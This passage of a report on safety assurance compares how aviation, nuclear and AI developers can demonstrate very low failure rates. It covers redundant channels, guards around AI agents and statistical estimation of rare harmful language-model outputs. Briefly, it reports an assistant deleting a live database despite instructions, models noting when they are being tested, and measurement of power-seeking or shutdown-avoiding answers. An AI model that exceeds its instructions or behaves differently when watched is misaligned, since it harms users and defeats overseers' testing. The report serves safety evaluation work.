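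The target for a whole encounter still has to be converted into a requirement for the network, which looks at one image at a time. The system collects 12 images and confirms a sign if the network detects it in enough of them, say six. If the network's mistakes on different images are independent, it can miss the sign in about 12% of images and still meet the target. But the images come from the same camera within seconds of each other. If low sun or a dirty lens makes the network miss the sign in all 12 whenever it misses one, it can miss the sign in only 0.02% of images. The same safety objective can therefore lead to requirements that differ by a factor of about 600, depending on how strongly the errors are correlated.

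An older comparison shows why the design of the whole system matters. In 2020, Lohn compared the best image classifiers of the time with the integrity levels. Even with five guesses per image, they were wrong more than 1% of the time, though those error rates are now out of date. Lohn calculated that a classifier processing ten images a second would need an accuracy of 99.999997% to meet aviation's limit of 10⁻³ per hour. Lohn noted that a system can be more reliable than its parts, but the calculation counts every misclassified image as a failure, whereas Pai's system fails only if it misses a sign altogether.

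Targets like Pai's are practical at the lower levels. By the 3/p rule, supporting level D's limit of 10⁻³ takes 3,000 failure-free hours, level C's limit of 10⁻⁵ takes 300,000, level B's takes 30 million, and level A's takes three billion. A developer could complete level C's 300,000 hours in about four months by running representative recordings through 100 copies of a model. The draft ED-324 therefore allows machine learning at roughly the levels where tests could support a numerical target. Above level C, a regulator would have to rely on evidence about the development process, which is less convincing for a trained model than for conventional software.

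Some researchers are looking for a way to reach level A. *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (2026) applies a method called Overarching Properties to an AI system that lines up an aircraft with a runway. The method replaces a fixed list of objectives with three claims that the developer must argue for: the intended behaviour is right, the system carries it out correctly, and anything else in the system is harmless. This removes the need to trace requirements to code, but the developer still has to find convincing evidence for each claim. The runway system is a case study, so it does not show that a regulator would accept the result.

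*Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), an FAA report on research from 2021 to 2024, recommends new AI-specific standards and certification processes. It also examines run-time assurance, in which engineers add a way to monitor the system and respond to problems during use. Adelard similarly advises nuclear operators to analyse the whole system around an AI component before focusing on the component.

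Frontier AI developers have no comparable standard for how they build a model. The main criticism in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) is that safety cases for these models concentrate on the decision to release them. These cases often rest on testers finding no dangerous behaviour in the finished model. Aerospace engineers, by contrast, rely on decisions they made throughout development to reduce the chance of harm, and treat tests as one part of the argument. A frontier developer could similarly change how it trains a model so that the model learns less about making weapons.

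The criticism is fair, and a record of such decisions would make a safety case stronger. But process evidence is convincing in aviation partly because aircraft built this way have flown for decades with few accidents. Frontier developers who documented their work just as carefully would not yet have a track record showing that doing so leads to fewer dangerous failures.

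## Dividing a target among redundant parts and guards

If a failure rate is too low to test, engineers can try to reach it by combining parts whose failure rates they can test. Suppose either of two parts can shut down a reactor, and each fails on one demand in a thousand. If their failures are independent, both fail on the same demand only once in a million. Testing the pair directly for that rate would take three million failure-free demands by the 3/p rule. Testing each part for a rate of one in a thousand takes about 3,700 failure-free demands at 97.5% confidence, which gives 95% confidence that both parts meet their targets.

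Three programs can also vote, so that the system fails only if at least two are wrong at once. Butler and Finelli calculate that if each program fails independently on one run in a million, the system fails on about three runs in a trillion. At one run a second, that is about 10⁻⁸ per hour. If the failures aren't independent, the system's failure probability could be anywhere from zero to about 1% per hour.

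Even a modest overlap between the parts' failures makes them fail together much more often. If 5% of the first part's failures also defeat the second, the reactor's two parts fail together on 5 × 10⁻⁵ of demands, fifty times as often as if they failed independently. Fixing failures unique to the second part would not lower this rate, because the shared failures would remain.

Measuring how often both parts fail together takes as much testing as dividing the target was meant to save. The first part fails once in a thousand demands, so for the pair to fail on at most two demands in a million, the second part can fail on no more than 0.2% of the demands where the first part fails. Showing this with 95% confidence takes 1,500 failures of the first part, with the second part working every time. Collecting those failures takes 1.5 million demands, the same number as testing the pair directly. Engineers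 therefore need some other reason to believe that the parts fail independently.

### Programs that fail together

Butler and Finelli accept that hardware parts break down nearly independently when they have separate housings and power supplies and are electrically isolated from each other. But two copies of a program contain the same faults. In N-version programming, separate teams therefore write a program each from the same specification, in the hope that the teams will make different mistakes.

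In the 1980s, Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently, and reported the results in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They had 27 students at two American universities each write a program that decides whether radar echoes warrant launching an interceptor missile. The students could not discuss the work with each other, and each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on the same million random inputs and compared the results with those of a trusted program.

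Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two of those. If failures had been independent, at least two programs would have failed together on only about 127 inputs, according to a calculation in the blog post *Reliability via N-version programming?* (Shape of Code, 2026). About half of the faults involved more than one program. For example, four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases when the arithmetic has limited precision.

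The programs were short, at most about 1,000 lines, and all solved the same problem. Knight and Leveson concluded only that N-version programming may be less reliable than the theory of independent failures predicts, not that it is useless.

Programs can fail together even if their programmers share no misconception, because some inputs are harder than others. Suppose 1% of inputs are hard, and each of two programs fails on a random tenth of the hard inputs and on no others. Each program then fails on one input in 1,000. Both fail on one hard input in 100, which is one input in 10,000 overall. That is 100 times the one in a million you would get by multiplying their failure rates.

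Butler and Finelli argue that no experiment can establish independence at very low failure rates. Suppose each version of a program fails once in 100,000 hours, and two versions fail together once in 10 million hours. Independent versions would fail together only about once in 10 billion hours. A tester who ran the two versions for 100 years would still have a better than 90% chance of seeing no joint failure, and might conclude that they were independent. Experiments can show that unreliable programs fail together, but any conclusion about highly reliable ones would always be an extrapolation.

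Separate versions still help on average. Burns and Littlewood, in *Reasoning about the Reliability of Multi-Version, Diverse Real-Time Systems*, point out that voting among three of Knight and Leveson's programs brought considerable benefits. Airbus has used diverse flight-control software for decades with a good record. But an assessor who has to approve a particular system needs to know how much diversity has improved that system, and can't learn this from an average over other programs.

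### One complex channel and one simple one

Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, found a case in which multiplication is valid. They consider two channels, either of which can make the system safe. Channel A is complex and will fail sometimes. Channel B is so simple that it may be perfect, meaning that it has no fault that could ever cause a critical failure. The argument runs as follows:

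1. If B is perfect, the system never fails. It can fail only if A fails and B is imperfect.
2. Assume the worst about an imperfect B, which is that it fails whenever A does.
3. Whether B is perfect does not change from one demand to the next. If the two probabilities are known, A's failure on a particular demand therefore gives no information about it.
4. The probability of system failure is then at most p_A × p_B, where p_A is the chance that A fails on a demand and p_B is the chance that B is imperfect.

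Hard demands don't upset this result, because step 2 already assumes that an imperfect B fails on every demand that defeats A.

In practice, assessors have to estimate both probabilities, and a single mistake could make both estimates wrong. For example, the engineers may have misunderstood what the system must do in an emergency. Littlewood and Rushby therefore set aside a probability C for faults common to both channels and assume that such a fault makes the system certain to fail. The bound becomes

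C + (1 − C) × P_A × P_B

where P_A and P_B are the assessors' estimates. With a C of 10⁻⁵, a P_A of 10⁻³ and a P_B of 10⁻², the probability of failure on demand is at most about 2 × 10⁻⁵. If engineers improved both channels to 10⁻⁴, the product would fall a thousandfold, but the bound would only halve, because C would make up almost all of it. Littlewood and Rushby suggest 10⁻⁵ as a plausible, conservative value for C, so this method alone can't support aviation's 10⁻⁹.

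### Sizewell B

The idea came from Littlewood's work on Sizewell B, where either of two protection systems can shut down the reactor. The primary one runs about 100,000 lines of software. The secondary one is hard-wired and much simpler, and does not depend on software.

*The use of computers in safety-critical applications* (Littlewood, Bainbridge and Bloomfield, 1998), the report of a British government advisory group, gives the required probabilities of failure on demand as 10⁻³ for the software-based system and 10⁻⁴ for the hard-wired one. Multiplying them gives 10⁻⁷ for the pair. But Littlewood and Rushby cite a recommended limit of 10⁻⁵ on claims about common-cause faults in British civil nuclear systems, which would make the claim for the pair a hundred times weaker.

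Several kinds of evidence supported the claim for the software. The programmers followed coding rules meant to exclude error-prone practices, and the program checks its inputs and memory for faults as it runs. *The Rigorous Retrospective Static Analysis of the Sizewell 'B' Primary Protection System* (Ward, 1993) reports an analysis of the code done after it was written. *Dynamic testing of the primary protection system [at Sizewell B]* (Tooley and Stokes, 1992) describes tests on a representative set of the equipment.

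A target of 10⁻³ is also modest enough to test. If a simulated emergency takes five minutes, running the 4,600 failure-free demands needed for 99% confidence takes 16 days, while testing a target of 10⁻⁴ takes 160 days. The advisory group thought 10⁻⁴ might be feasible at considerable expense, but much stricter targets would not be.

A minister told Parliament that the primary system would protect against all faults and the secondary one only against "the less unlikely faults" (Hansard, 1989). For the rarest faults, the plant therefore depends on the primary system's software alone. This can be reasonable, because a rare emergency contributes little risk even if the software handles it only 999 times in 1,000. But the two systems' failure probabilities can be combined only for emergencies that both are designed to handle.

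### Guards for AI components

The advisory group recommended against neural networks in systems that need high integrity, because their behaviour can be unpredictable and hard to validate. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, suggest that such systems could still use AI for the complex work, under a guard built by conventional methods. If the guard is simple enough to be possibly perfect, the two-channel argument applies, and the AI has to meet only a moderate failure-rate target.

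For example, an AI-controlled drone may be safe as long as it stays inside a certain block of airspace. Ordinary navigation and guidance systems, which don't need machine learning, can locate the drone and turn it back at the boundary.

A self-driving car is harder to guard because the guard has to know where the other road users are. Conventional software can detect some obstacles and brake, but not for every hazard. Bloomfield and Rushby cite tests in which automatic emergency braking had some effect on rear-end collisions and none on sideways collisions at intersections. A guard that perceives more may itself need machine learning, which would make it as hard to assure as the system it protects. If the guard instead relies on the car's own perception, it will miss any pedestrian the car misses.

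More sensors do not automatically solve this. The radar and lidar (a laser-based sensor) on an Uber test car detected a pedestrian for more than five seconds before the car hit and killed her in Arizona in 2018. The software kept changing its classification of her, from vehicle to bicycle to unknown, and never correctly predicted her path.

Sometimes engineers can change the task so that a simple guard is enough. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest running an autonomous shuttle bus on its own track, where it would not need sophisticated perception.

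A guard must also be able to act on what it detects. In 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped over Europe because their tanks had run dry, although there was fuel elsewhere on the aircraft. According to Littlewood and Rushby, a separate computer monitored the fuel level, but the warning system discarded its alarm unless both main fuel computers had failed. They think the designers may have wanted to avoid false alarms. False alarms are a real drawback of guards, since each guard adds another way to stop a system that is working properly. A guard that wrongly blocked one task in 10,000 would block 1,000 tasks a day for the agent that carries out 10 million.

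That agent's target was one wiped database a year, or 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰ failures per task. Suppose tests have convinced the developer that the agent tries to wipe a company's records on at most one task in a million, and a permission system is supposed to block every attempt. The product of the two probabilities then meets the target if the chance that the permission system is imperfect is below about one in 3,700. Littlewood and Rushby consider chances of imperfection between 10⁻² and 10⁻⁴ credible for thoroughly verified channels, so this requirement is demanding but possible to meet.

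Faults common to the agent and the permission system matter less here than in the general bound. Even if such a fault defeated the permission system, the agent would try to wipe the records on at most one task in a million, so a C of 10⁻⁵ adds at most 10⁻¹¹. This holds only if the tests detect every way of wiping them. If the developer overlooked a way when designing both the tests and the permission system, neither figure would cover it.

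The guard therefore replaces 11 billion tests with a few million tests and a careful verification of the permission system. But it protects only against wiped records, and subtler harms have no guard as simple.

In a 2025 paper, Bloomfield and Rushby found no mention of guards or layered defences in any of the corporate or national AI safety frameworks they examined. The frameworks relied on adjusting the model itself, an approach they compare to a fox guarding the henhouse. The criticism is strongest for agents, because their actions pass through conventional software that could block them.

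### Errors shared between AI models

If no simple guard exists, a developer might have a second AI model check the first. How much this helps depends on how often the two make the same mistakes. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) measured how often AI-written programs share mistakes in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, which repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment with the same specification. They used 23 models in five coding tools, and each model wrote one program in each of three languages. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests and were then run on a million inputs.

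| | Students | AI coding agents |
|---|---|---|
| Programs tested | 27 | 48 |
| Programs that never failed | 6 | 27 |
| Average failures per program | 702 | 387 |
| Inputs on which two or more failed | 1,255 | 429 |
| Expected number if independent | 127 | 115 |

The agents' programs failed less often than the students', but they still failed together far more often than independence predicts. Ron and colleagues could compare failures in 158 pairs of programs from different tools. In 87 of these pairs, the two programs failed on exactly the same inputs. The task required the smallest circle that contains three points, but many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three, which is sometimes larger.

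Ron and colleagues also tried every group of three programs with majority voting. The average number of failures per million inputs fell from 387 for single programs to 131 for groups, and 68% of the groups never failed, compared with 56% of single programs. They consider this strong evidence that the method is useful, but most of the improvement in the average came from outvoting one program that failed 10,469 times. Without that program, the single-program average would have been about 173. If failures had been independent, the average group would have failed about 0.3 times per million inputs instead of 131.

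The results come from a single programming task whose specification has been public for decades, so the models may have learned from the same discussions of it. Newer models may also make fewer mistakes. But the results are a good reason not to multiply the failure rates of two models, even if the models come from different companies.

A second model can still be useful in front of a guard. Bloomfield and Rushby describe how nuclear plants place a limitation system between the normal controls and the emergency shutdown system. The safety claim depends on the shutdown system, which the plant needs less often because of the limitation system. If a second model caught 95% of the agent's attempts to wipe records, the permission system would face a twentieth as many, and the acceptable chance that it is imperfect would rise from one in 3,700 to about one in 190. The developer could support the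 95% figure by testing the second model on only 60 typical attempts, provided it caught them all.

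## Estimating rare failures of language models

The 3/p rule counts each test as a pass or a fail. Developers can get more information from testing a language model, because it picks each token (a word or part of a word) according to probabilities they can read. They can use these to calculate how likely the model was to give a particular harmful answer, even if it gave a harmless one. The calculation reveals even a one in a million chance of that answer, which almost any ordinary test would miss.

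Whether this beats the 3/p rule depends on the source of the uncertainty. Both the user's next prompt and the model's answer to it are uncertain. Pai's formula assumes that a system either always or never fails on a given input, but a language model may fail on a prompt x with any probability q(x).

A developer can use token probabilities to find q(x), the probability that the model fails on prompt x, but only for the prompts in the test. If q(x) is zero for 1,000 randomly chosen prompts, the developer can conclude with 95% confidence only that no more than about 0.3% of all prompts fail every time. Token probabilities can therefore replace much of the testing on a single prompt, but to estimate the failure rate across prompts, the developer also has to make assumptions about the untested ones.

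### Forecasting the worst query

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, make such an assumption about the most dangerous prompts. Their method has five steps:

1. Choose a bad output, such as instructions for making chlorine gas, and collect 100 to 1,000 queries that might produce it.
2. Measure each query's elicitation probability q, the chance that the model responds to it with the bad output.
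3. Convert each q into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln q), which rises as q rises.
4. Fit a straight line, ln S = aψ + b, to the ten highest scores, where S is the share of queries that score above ψ. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, gives some reason to expect a straight line at high scores.
5. Extend the line to S = 1/n and convert the score there back into a probability. This is the forecast for the worst of n queries.

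Suppose the worst query in 100 has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁶ and the worst in 1,000 has 10⁻⁴. On the fitted line, the exponent shrinks by a third each time the number of queries grows tenfold, so the forecast is 0.2% for the worst query in 10,000 and 1.7% for the worst in 100,000. The developer would have this warning even though the model probably never failed during the test.

Jones and colleagues tried the method on 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A language model wrote 100,000 queries about each substance, and the team used up to 1,000 of them to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. To save computation, they mostly measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence.

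The forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of 50. A simpler method, which fits a normal curve to all the scores, was off by an average factor of 250. The new method's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler method.

The forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 powers of ten, so the other 28% must have missed by a factor of more than 3,000 on average. Larger tests made the forecasts more accurate, with 86% falling within a factor of ten when the team used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000.

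A model can phrase harmful instructions in many ways, so the probability that it produces one particular sentence understates the danger. The team therefore also sampled 100 to 500 answers to each query from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a keyword. The average error fell to a factor of 1.5. But a few hundred samples can't detect very small probabilities, so this experiment covered much more common failures. It also lost most of the reduction in testing, since 1,000 queries with 100 answers each require 100,000 tests.

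Of the quantities forecast, the closest to a failure rate is the chance that at least one of n answers is harmful. This chance is 1 − (1 − q₁)(1 − q₂)…(1 − qₙ), where qᵢ is the chance that the i-th answer is harmful. Forecasts of it from 1,000 queries were wrong by a factor of 20 on average.

Jones and colleagues also forecast how often a model would select multiple-choice answers that involved seeking power or avoiding shutdown, under 100,000 sets of instructions. Their forecasts of the highest probability of such an answer were off by 5 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the simpler method.

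Given these results, the method is useful as an early warning, but it doesn't replace the 3/p rule, which gives a limit on the failure rate with a stated confidence. The forecasts have no error bars, and the experiments extrapolate by at most a factor of 1,000. Jones and colleagues expect the line, which is fitted to ten points, to hold for billions of queries, but nobody has checked it at that scale.

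### Making failures common enough to count

A developer can use importance sampling to estimate how often a model fails on a single prompt. The developer alters the model so that it fails more often, then corrects the estimate for the alteration. Suppose the altered model fails on 10% of its answers, and each failed answer is 10,000 times as likely to come from the altered model as from the original. Each failure then counts as one ten-thousandth of a failure, so the estimated failure rate of the original model is 10⁻⁵. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to harmful answers, altering the model by adjusting its internal activity. The estimate is right on average, provided the altered model can produce every failure that the original can.

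Safety fine-tuning, which is extra training to suppress a behaviour, offers another way to alter a model. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, run its effect in reverse. In their main example, someone has fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, an openly available model, to write code that compares two secrets in a constant time. The model fails if it writes an ordinary comparison, because the time this takes can leak information about the secret. Two thousand attempts usually produce no failures. ALE works like this:

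1. For each possible next token, subtract the fine-tuned model's log-probability from the original model's. Add α times this difference to the original model's log-probabilities and rescale. An α of −1 gives the fine-tuned model, 0 gives the original, and higher values make the suppressed failure more common.
2. Generate answers at several values of α and measure how far the model's probabilities have moved from the original's. Nobody has to judge these answers. Use the measurements to pick a value at which failures should be frequent but still increasing steadily. In the example this was 4.5.
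3. Generate about 1,000 answers at that value and judge them. In the example, 124 of 1,024 failed, or 12%.
4. Use the token probabilities of the failed answers to calculate how quickly each would become rarer as α falls. Their average is the slope s of the logarithm of the failure rate. Follow this slope down to the fine-tuned model.

The last step multiplies the measured rate by exp(−5.5s), because α falls by 5.5, from 4.5 to −1. If the slope s were 1.7, the estimate would be about 10⁻⁵. A slope 10% steeper or shallower would change the estimate by a factor of about 2.5.

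Reichherzer and colleagues compared ALE with direct counts for 41 failure rates, some as low as a few in 100,000. ALE's estimate was within a factor of three of the direct count in 37 cases. On short pieces of code, each estimate took about 3,600 answers, of which 1,024 needed judging. Under the 3/p rule, supporting a limit of 10⁻⁵ takes 300,000 tests without a failure. That is about 80 times as many answers, although each ALE answer requires running two models.

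About one estimate in ten was off by more than a factor of three, so a developer would want an estimate well below the target. The worst underestimate was an eighth of the true rate. Importance sampling was sometimes much less accurate when a task allowed several kinds of failure. In one task, the altered model produced none of the faulty programs that the fine-tuned model had written, and importance sampling estimated the failure rate at about 1% of its true value. ALE's estimate for the same task was 31% too high. On short code, where failures took only one form, a version of importance sampling was slightly more accurate than ALE but needed four times as many judged answers.

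All this evidence comes from one fairly small model writing short pieces of code. If ALE works for agents, it would help most with the moderate targets that a guard makes possible. An agent behind a permission system can try to wipe a company's records on at most one task in a million and still meet its target. That rate is about ten times lower than the rate of the rarest failures in these experiments. Without the guard, the target is 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰, which is tens of thousands of times lower than the rate of those failures.

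### Splitting promising answers

In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) estimate the probability of rare outputs by choosing which half-written answers to continue, without changing the model. Suppose a model has started 1,000 answers, each with a weight of 1/1,000, and ten of them look as if they could turn toxic. The program replaces those ten with a total of 500 copies and divides their combined weight equally, so each copy has a weight of 1/50,000. It reduces the other 990 answers to 500, which share the remaining weight. Each copy that ends up toxic adds 1/50,000 to the estimated probability of a toxic answer.

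This estimate is right on average however the program groups the answers, but a poor grouping makes it less precise. In one test, a very small model continued a children's story, and the probability of a toxic continuation was about 1.24 × 10⁻⁵. The best grouping used the model's internal activity at first and a toxicity score later. Direct sampling would need about twice as many answers to be as precise. Grouping by toxicity score alone was less precise than direct sampling. Even with the best grouping, the estimates from separate runs had a standard deviation of 2.0 × 10⁻⁵, which is larger than the probability being estimated.

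The method also lets a developer reuse the answers if the definition of a failure changes. When Liu and colleagues loosened their definition of toxic, reused answers from methods that alter the model gave estimates about 60% too low, while reused answers from the better weighted groupings gave estimates within about 2% of the true value.

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, estimate probabilities from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁵, but in a simpler setting. Their models always choose the likeliest token, so chance enters only through the input. They ask how often a random input makes a particular token the model's first choice, and answer with a method called multilevel splitting:

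1. Draw a population of activations, the numbers inside the model from which it calculates its next token.
2. Keep those that come closest to producing the chosen token, copy them and vary the copies slightly.
3. Raise the bar and repeat until the survivors produce the token.
4. Multiply together the shares that survived each round.

If one in ten samples survives each round, nine rounds reach a probability of one in a billion, although no single round involves a rare event. Earlier researchers had run about 4.3 billion random inputs to get reference values by direct sampling. Parulekar and Liu tested models with one, two and four layers, far smaller than any commercial chatbot. They also drew activations from a fitted statistical distribution instead of from real text, and some estimates were far too low where that distribution fitted the extremes badly.

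An underestimate of a dangerous failure is usually worse than an overestimate, so Parulekar and Liu also propose a new way of scoring such methods. If the true probability is p and the estimate is r, the penalty is

∫ (t − p) / (t + ε)^α dt, from t = p to t = r

Here α is unrelated to the α in ALE. The small constant ε keeps the penalty finite when a method returns an estimate of zero, as some do for the rarest events. When α is 1.5, estimates ten times too high and ten times too low receive about the same penalty. When α is 2, the penalty for the low estimate is nearly five times the penalty for the high one.

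Which method performs best depends on how underestimates and overestimates are penalized. With equal penalties, multilevel splitting performed better than the strongest alternative on two of the three models and tied on the third. When underestimates were penalized more heavily, the alternative performed better because it tended to overestimate. A regulator might reasonably prefer the alternative, even though it is less accurate.

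### RoMA and the normal curve

Levy and Perl's certification scheme uses a tool called RoMA (Robustness Measurement and Assessment), which Levy and Katz (2021), in *RoMA*, developed for image classifiers. It estimates how often small random changes to an input would cause a confident mistake:

1. Take an input that the classifier gets right and make many randomly altered copies, such as images with added noise.
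2. For each copy, record the highest confidence score that the classifier gives to any wrong label.
3. Check whether these scores follow a normal curve. If they don't, apply a mathematical transformation and check again. If they still don't, stop without a result.
4. Work out how much of the curve lies above the score that would count as a confident mistake.

In one example with 10,000 altered images, the scores had a mean of 0.499 and a standard deviation of 0.059. A score above 0.6 counted as a confident mistake. That threshold is about 1.7 standard deviations above the mean, and about 4% of a normal distribution lies above it, so the estimated failure rate was 4%.

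An extension called gRoMA repeats this for many inputs in a category and averages the results. The average failure rate can differ considerably between categories. Levy and Katz found a rate of 2.9% for pictures of cats and 0.6% for pictures of trucks.

The results apply only to random changes of the chosen kind and size. They don't cover deliberate attacks or unfamiliar kinds of input. Levy, Ashrov and Katz (2025), in *Towards Robust LLMs*, extended the method to language models, but only to models that sort text into categories, such as positive and negative reviews. Whether the scores follow a normal curve depends on the changes:

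| Change to the input | Share of inputs with normally distributed scores |
|---|---|
| Noise in images, before transformation | 13% |
| Noise in images, after transformation if needed | 82–90% |
| Words swapped for similar ones | 75–82% |
| Typing errors | Scores failed the check, even after transformation |

Even a successful check is weak evidence about very rare failures. On a normal curve, a one-in-a-billion event lies about six standard deviations from the mean, but 1,000 samples rarely extend much beyond three. Suppose one altered image in 10,000 causes a confident mistake for a reason that doesn't affect the rest. A sample of 1,000 has a 90% chance of containing no such image, so the curve would look normal even though the failure rate was 100,000 times aviation's 10⁻⁹.

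Levy and colleagues compared RoMA with exact calculations on small networks and found that it was accurate to within about one percentage point. Those networks failed on 10% to 95% of altered inputs, and one percentage point is ten million times larger than a failure rate of 10⁻⁹. For typing errors, RoMA's estimates were also close to a full count, although the scores didn't fit its assumption of a normal distribution. If RoMA works for common failures even when this assumption is false, its accuracy there is little evidence that the assumption holds for rare ones.

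Levy and Perl propose using gRoMA to certify an emergency braking system to 10⁻⁹ with 99% confidence. To limit the error in gRoMA's average, they use Hoeffding's inequality, which requires at least

n = ln(1/0.01) / (2t²)

images for a margin of error t. The margin can't be larger than the limit itself, so t is at most 10⁻⁹ and n is at least 2.3 × 10¹⁸. The ordinary test for the same limit needs 4.6 billion failure-free trials, about 500 million times fewer.

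Levy and Perl acknowledge that the inequality is conservative. A better inequality could reduce the number of images needed, but not far below a billion without further assumptions. A model that always fails on a few images in a billion has an average failure rate above the limit, but a much smaller sample would probably contain none of those images.

When the scores for a set of inputs aren't normally distributed, Levy and Perl suggest narrowing the certificate to a related set whose scores are, such as swapped words instead of typing errors. This makes the mathematics valid, but the certificate then doesn't cover typing errors, which users will still make.

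### What the estimates take for granted

Anyone who uses these methods to predict failures in service relies on three premises:

- The failures that testers can measure predict the rarer ones that they can't.
- The test queries resemble the queries in real use.
- The model behaves in use as it does in tests.

The experiments give some support to the first, at least down to about 10⁻⁵, with occasional large errors. They provide much less evidence about the other two. Jones and colleagues drew their test and simulated deployment queries from the same source. They suggest taking test queries from past conversations or a small trial, but note that attackers may adapt to the model.

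Models sometimes behave differently in tests than in use. In 2026, safety evaluators reported that some frontier models write during tests that they are being tested. These remarks show that the models can sometimes detect a test, though they don't prove that the models would behave differently outside one. If a model detected nine tests in ten and never failed those, its measured failure rate would be a tenth of its rate in use. If it detected every test, its measured rate would be zero whatever its rate in use. Token probabilities would not correct this error, because they come from the same tests.

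Replaying real conversations makes tests harder for the model to recognise. Jones and colleagues also suggest tracking the highest elicitation probabilities in live traffic to forecast how much longer a service can run at low risk. Tracking live traffic largely avoids relying on the last two premises, but the developer has to release the model first.

### How reliable agents are today

Ordinary tests are enough to reveal many of the failures of current AI agents. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested agents built on 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They borrowed four aspects of reliability from safety engineering and measured them in twelve ways:

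- Consistency is whether an agent gets the same result, by similar steps and at similar cost, when it repeats a task.
- Robustness is whether it does as well when a tool fails, a data format changes or someone rewords the instructions.
- Predictability is whether its stated confidence matches how often it succeeds, and separates its successes from its failures.
- Safety is how rarely it breaks rules, such as checking a customer's identity, and how little harm results when it does.

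To measure consistency, they ran each task five times and calculated (2s − 1)², where s is the share of runs that succeeded. The score is 1 if all five runs succeed or all five fail, and 0.36 if four succeed. An agent that always completes the same 80% of tasks scores 1, while one that completes every task four times out of five scores 0.36. Both are 80% accurate, but only the first agent's users can learn which tasks to give it.

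Accuracy rose considerably over the two years, while overall reliability improved only slightly. It improved moderately on τ-bench, which simulates customer service, and almost not at all on GAIA, a set of research and file-handling tasks. Agents often failed at tasks they had completed on another run. Most handled faulty tools well, but many did worse when someone reworded the instructions. Newer models estimated their chances of success better and broke fewer rules. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violations.

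Rabanser and colleagues kept safety out of the overall score because an average could hide a rare catastrophe among many good results. They cite a case in which an AI assistant from the software company Replit deleted a live database despite instructions not to.

Tests such as τ-bench can measure how often agents make common mistakes, but they are far too small to rule out a rare catastrophe. If an agent ran τ-bench's 26 tasks five times each and caused no severe harm in any of the 130 runs, the 3/p rule would put the upper limit on its rate of severe harm at 2.3% per task. That is more than 80 million times the rate allowed by a target of one wiped database a year. Even that limit is too optimistic, because five runs of the same task are not independent tests.

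## What each further reduction in failure rate costs

How much extra effort a stricter target takes depends on the kind of work needed to meet it. The amount of testing is inversely proportional to the target failure rate, so demonstrating a rate ten times lower takes ten times as much testing. Prescribed work rises in steps from one assurance level to the next. Some engineers describe a third pattern, in which each further "nine" of reliability, such as the step from 99% to 99.9%, takes about as much effort as the one before. Andrej Karpathy, Tesla's former director of AI, described self-driving cars this way in a 2025 interview.

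The table compares how effort would rise under each pattern, starting from a target failure rate of 10⁻³. For prescribed work, the number of DO-178C objectives is a crude measure of effort.

| Target failure rate | Testing | Prescribed work | Equal effort per nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 100 | 2.4 | 1.7 |
| 10⁻⁷ | 10,000 | 2.7 | 2.3 |
| 10⁻⁹ | 1,000,000 | 2.7 | 3 |

The testing column is the most reliable because it follows from the 3/p rule. It assumes that every test takes the same effort and that the system is good enough to pass. It covers only the effort needed to demonstrate a failure rate, not the effort needed to achieve it.

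Karpathy's rule that each nine takes the same amount of work is about achieving a lower failure rate, and Butler and Finelli's data give it some support. On the line they fitted to program A1, each repair cut the failure probability by about three quarters, so gaining a nine took about 1.7 repairs at any point on the line. If every repair is equally hard, every nine takes the same effort. But the bugs get harder to find, because on the same line each one takes about four times as long to appear as the last. The effort per nine can therefore stay level only while failures are common enough to find. After that, the effort of finding them grows the way testing effort does. A company with a million cars on the road can keep the effort per nine level for longer than a company with a hundred.

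Even if each additional nine of reliability takes the same effort, that effort can be large. Karpathy estimated that Tesla added two or three nines in his roughly five years there. At that pace, another six would take 10 to 15 years.

The prescribed-work column is the hardest to interpret, because nobody has shown that the work produces the failure rate in the same row.

### What developers have paid

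COCOMO II, a model for estimating how much work a software project will take, includes a multiplier for required reliability. Boehm and colleagues (2000), in *Software Cost Estimation with COCOMO II*, based its multipliers on data from 161 projects and on expert judgment. The model multiplies normal effort by 0.82 if a failure would cause only slight inconvenience, by 1.10 if it would cause a large financial loss, and by 1.26 if it would put lives at risk. Going from the lowest rating to the highest adds about 54% to the estimated effort.

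That is a gentle slope, but the ratings describe how much harm a failure could do, not how often the finished programs failed. The figures therefore show what careful developers tend to spend, but not how much reliability they got for it.

Costs rise more steeply for medical devices. Makower, Meer and Denend (2010), in *FDA Impact on U.S. Medical Technology Innovation*, surveyed American device companies about the cost of bringing a product from concept to market. The average was about $31 million for a low-to-moderate-risk device and $94 million for a high-risk device, of which about $75 million was spent on stages linked to the regulator. The companies had an interest in making regulation look expensive. High-risk devices also tend to be more complicated, so they would probably cost more to develop even under the same rules.

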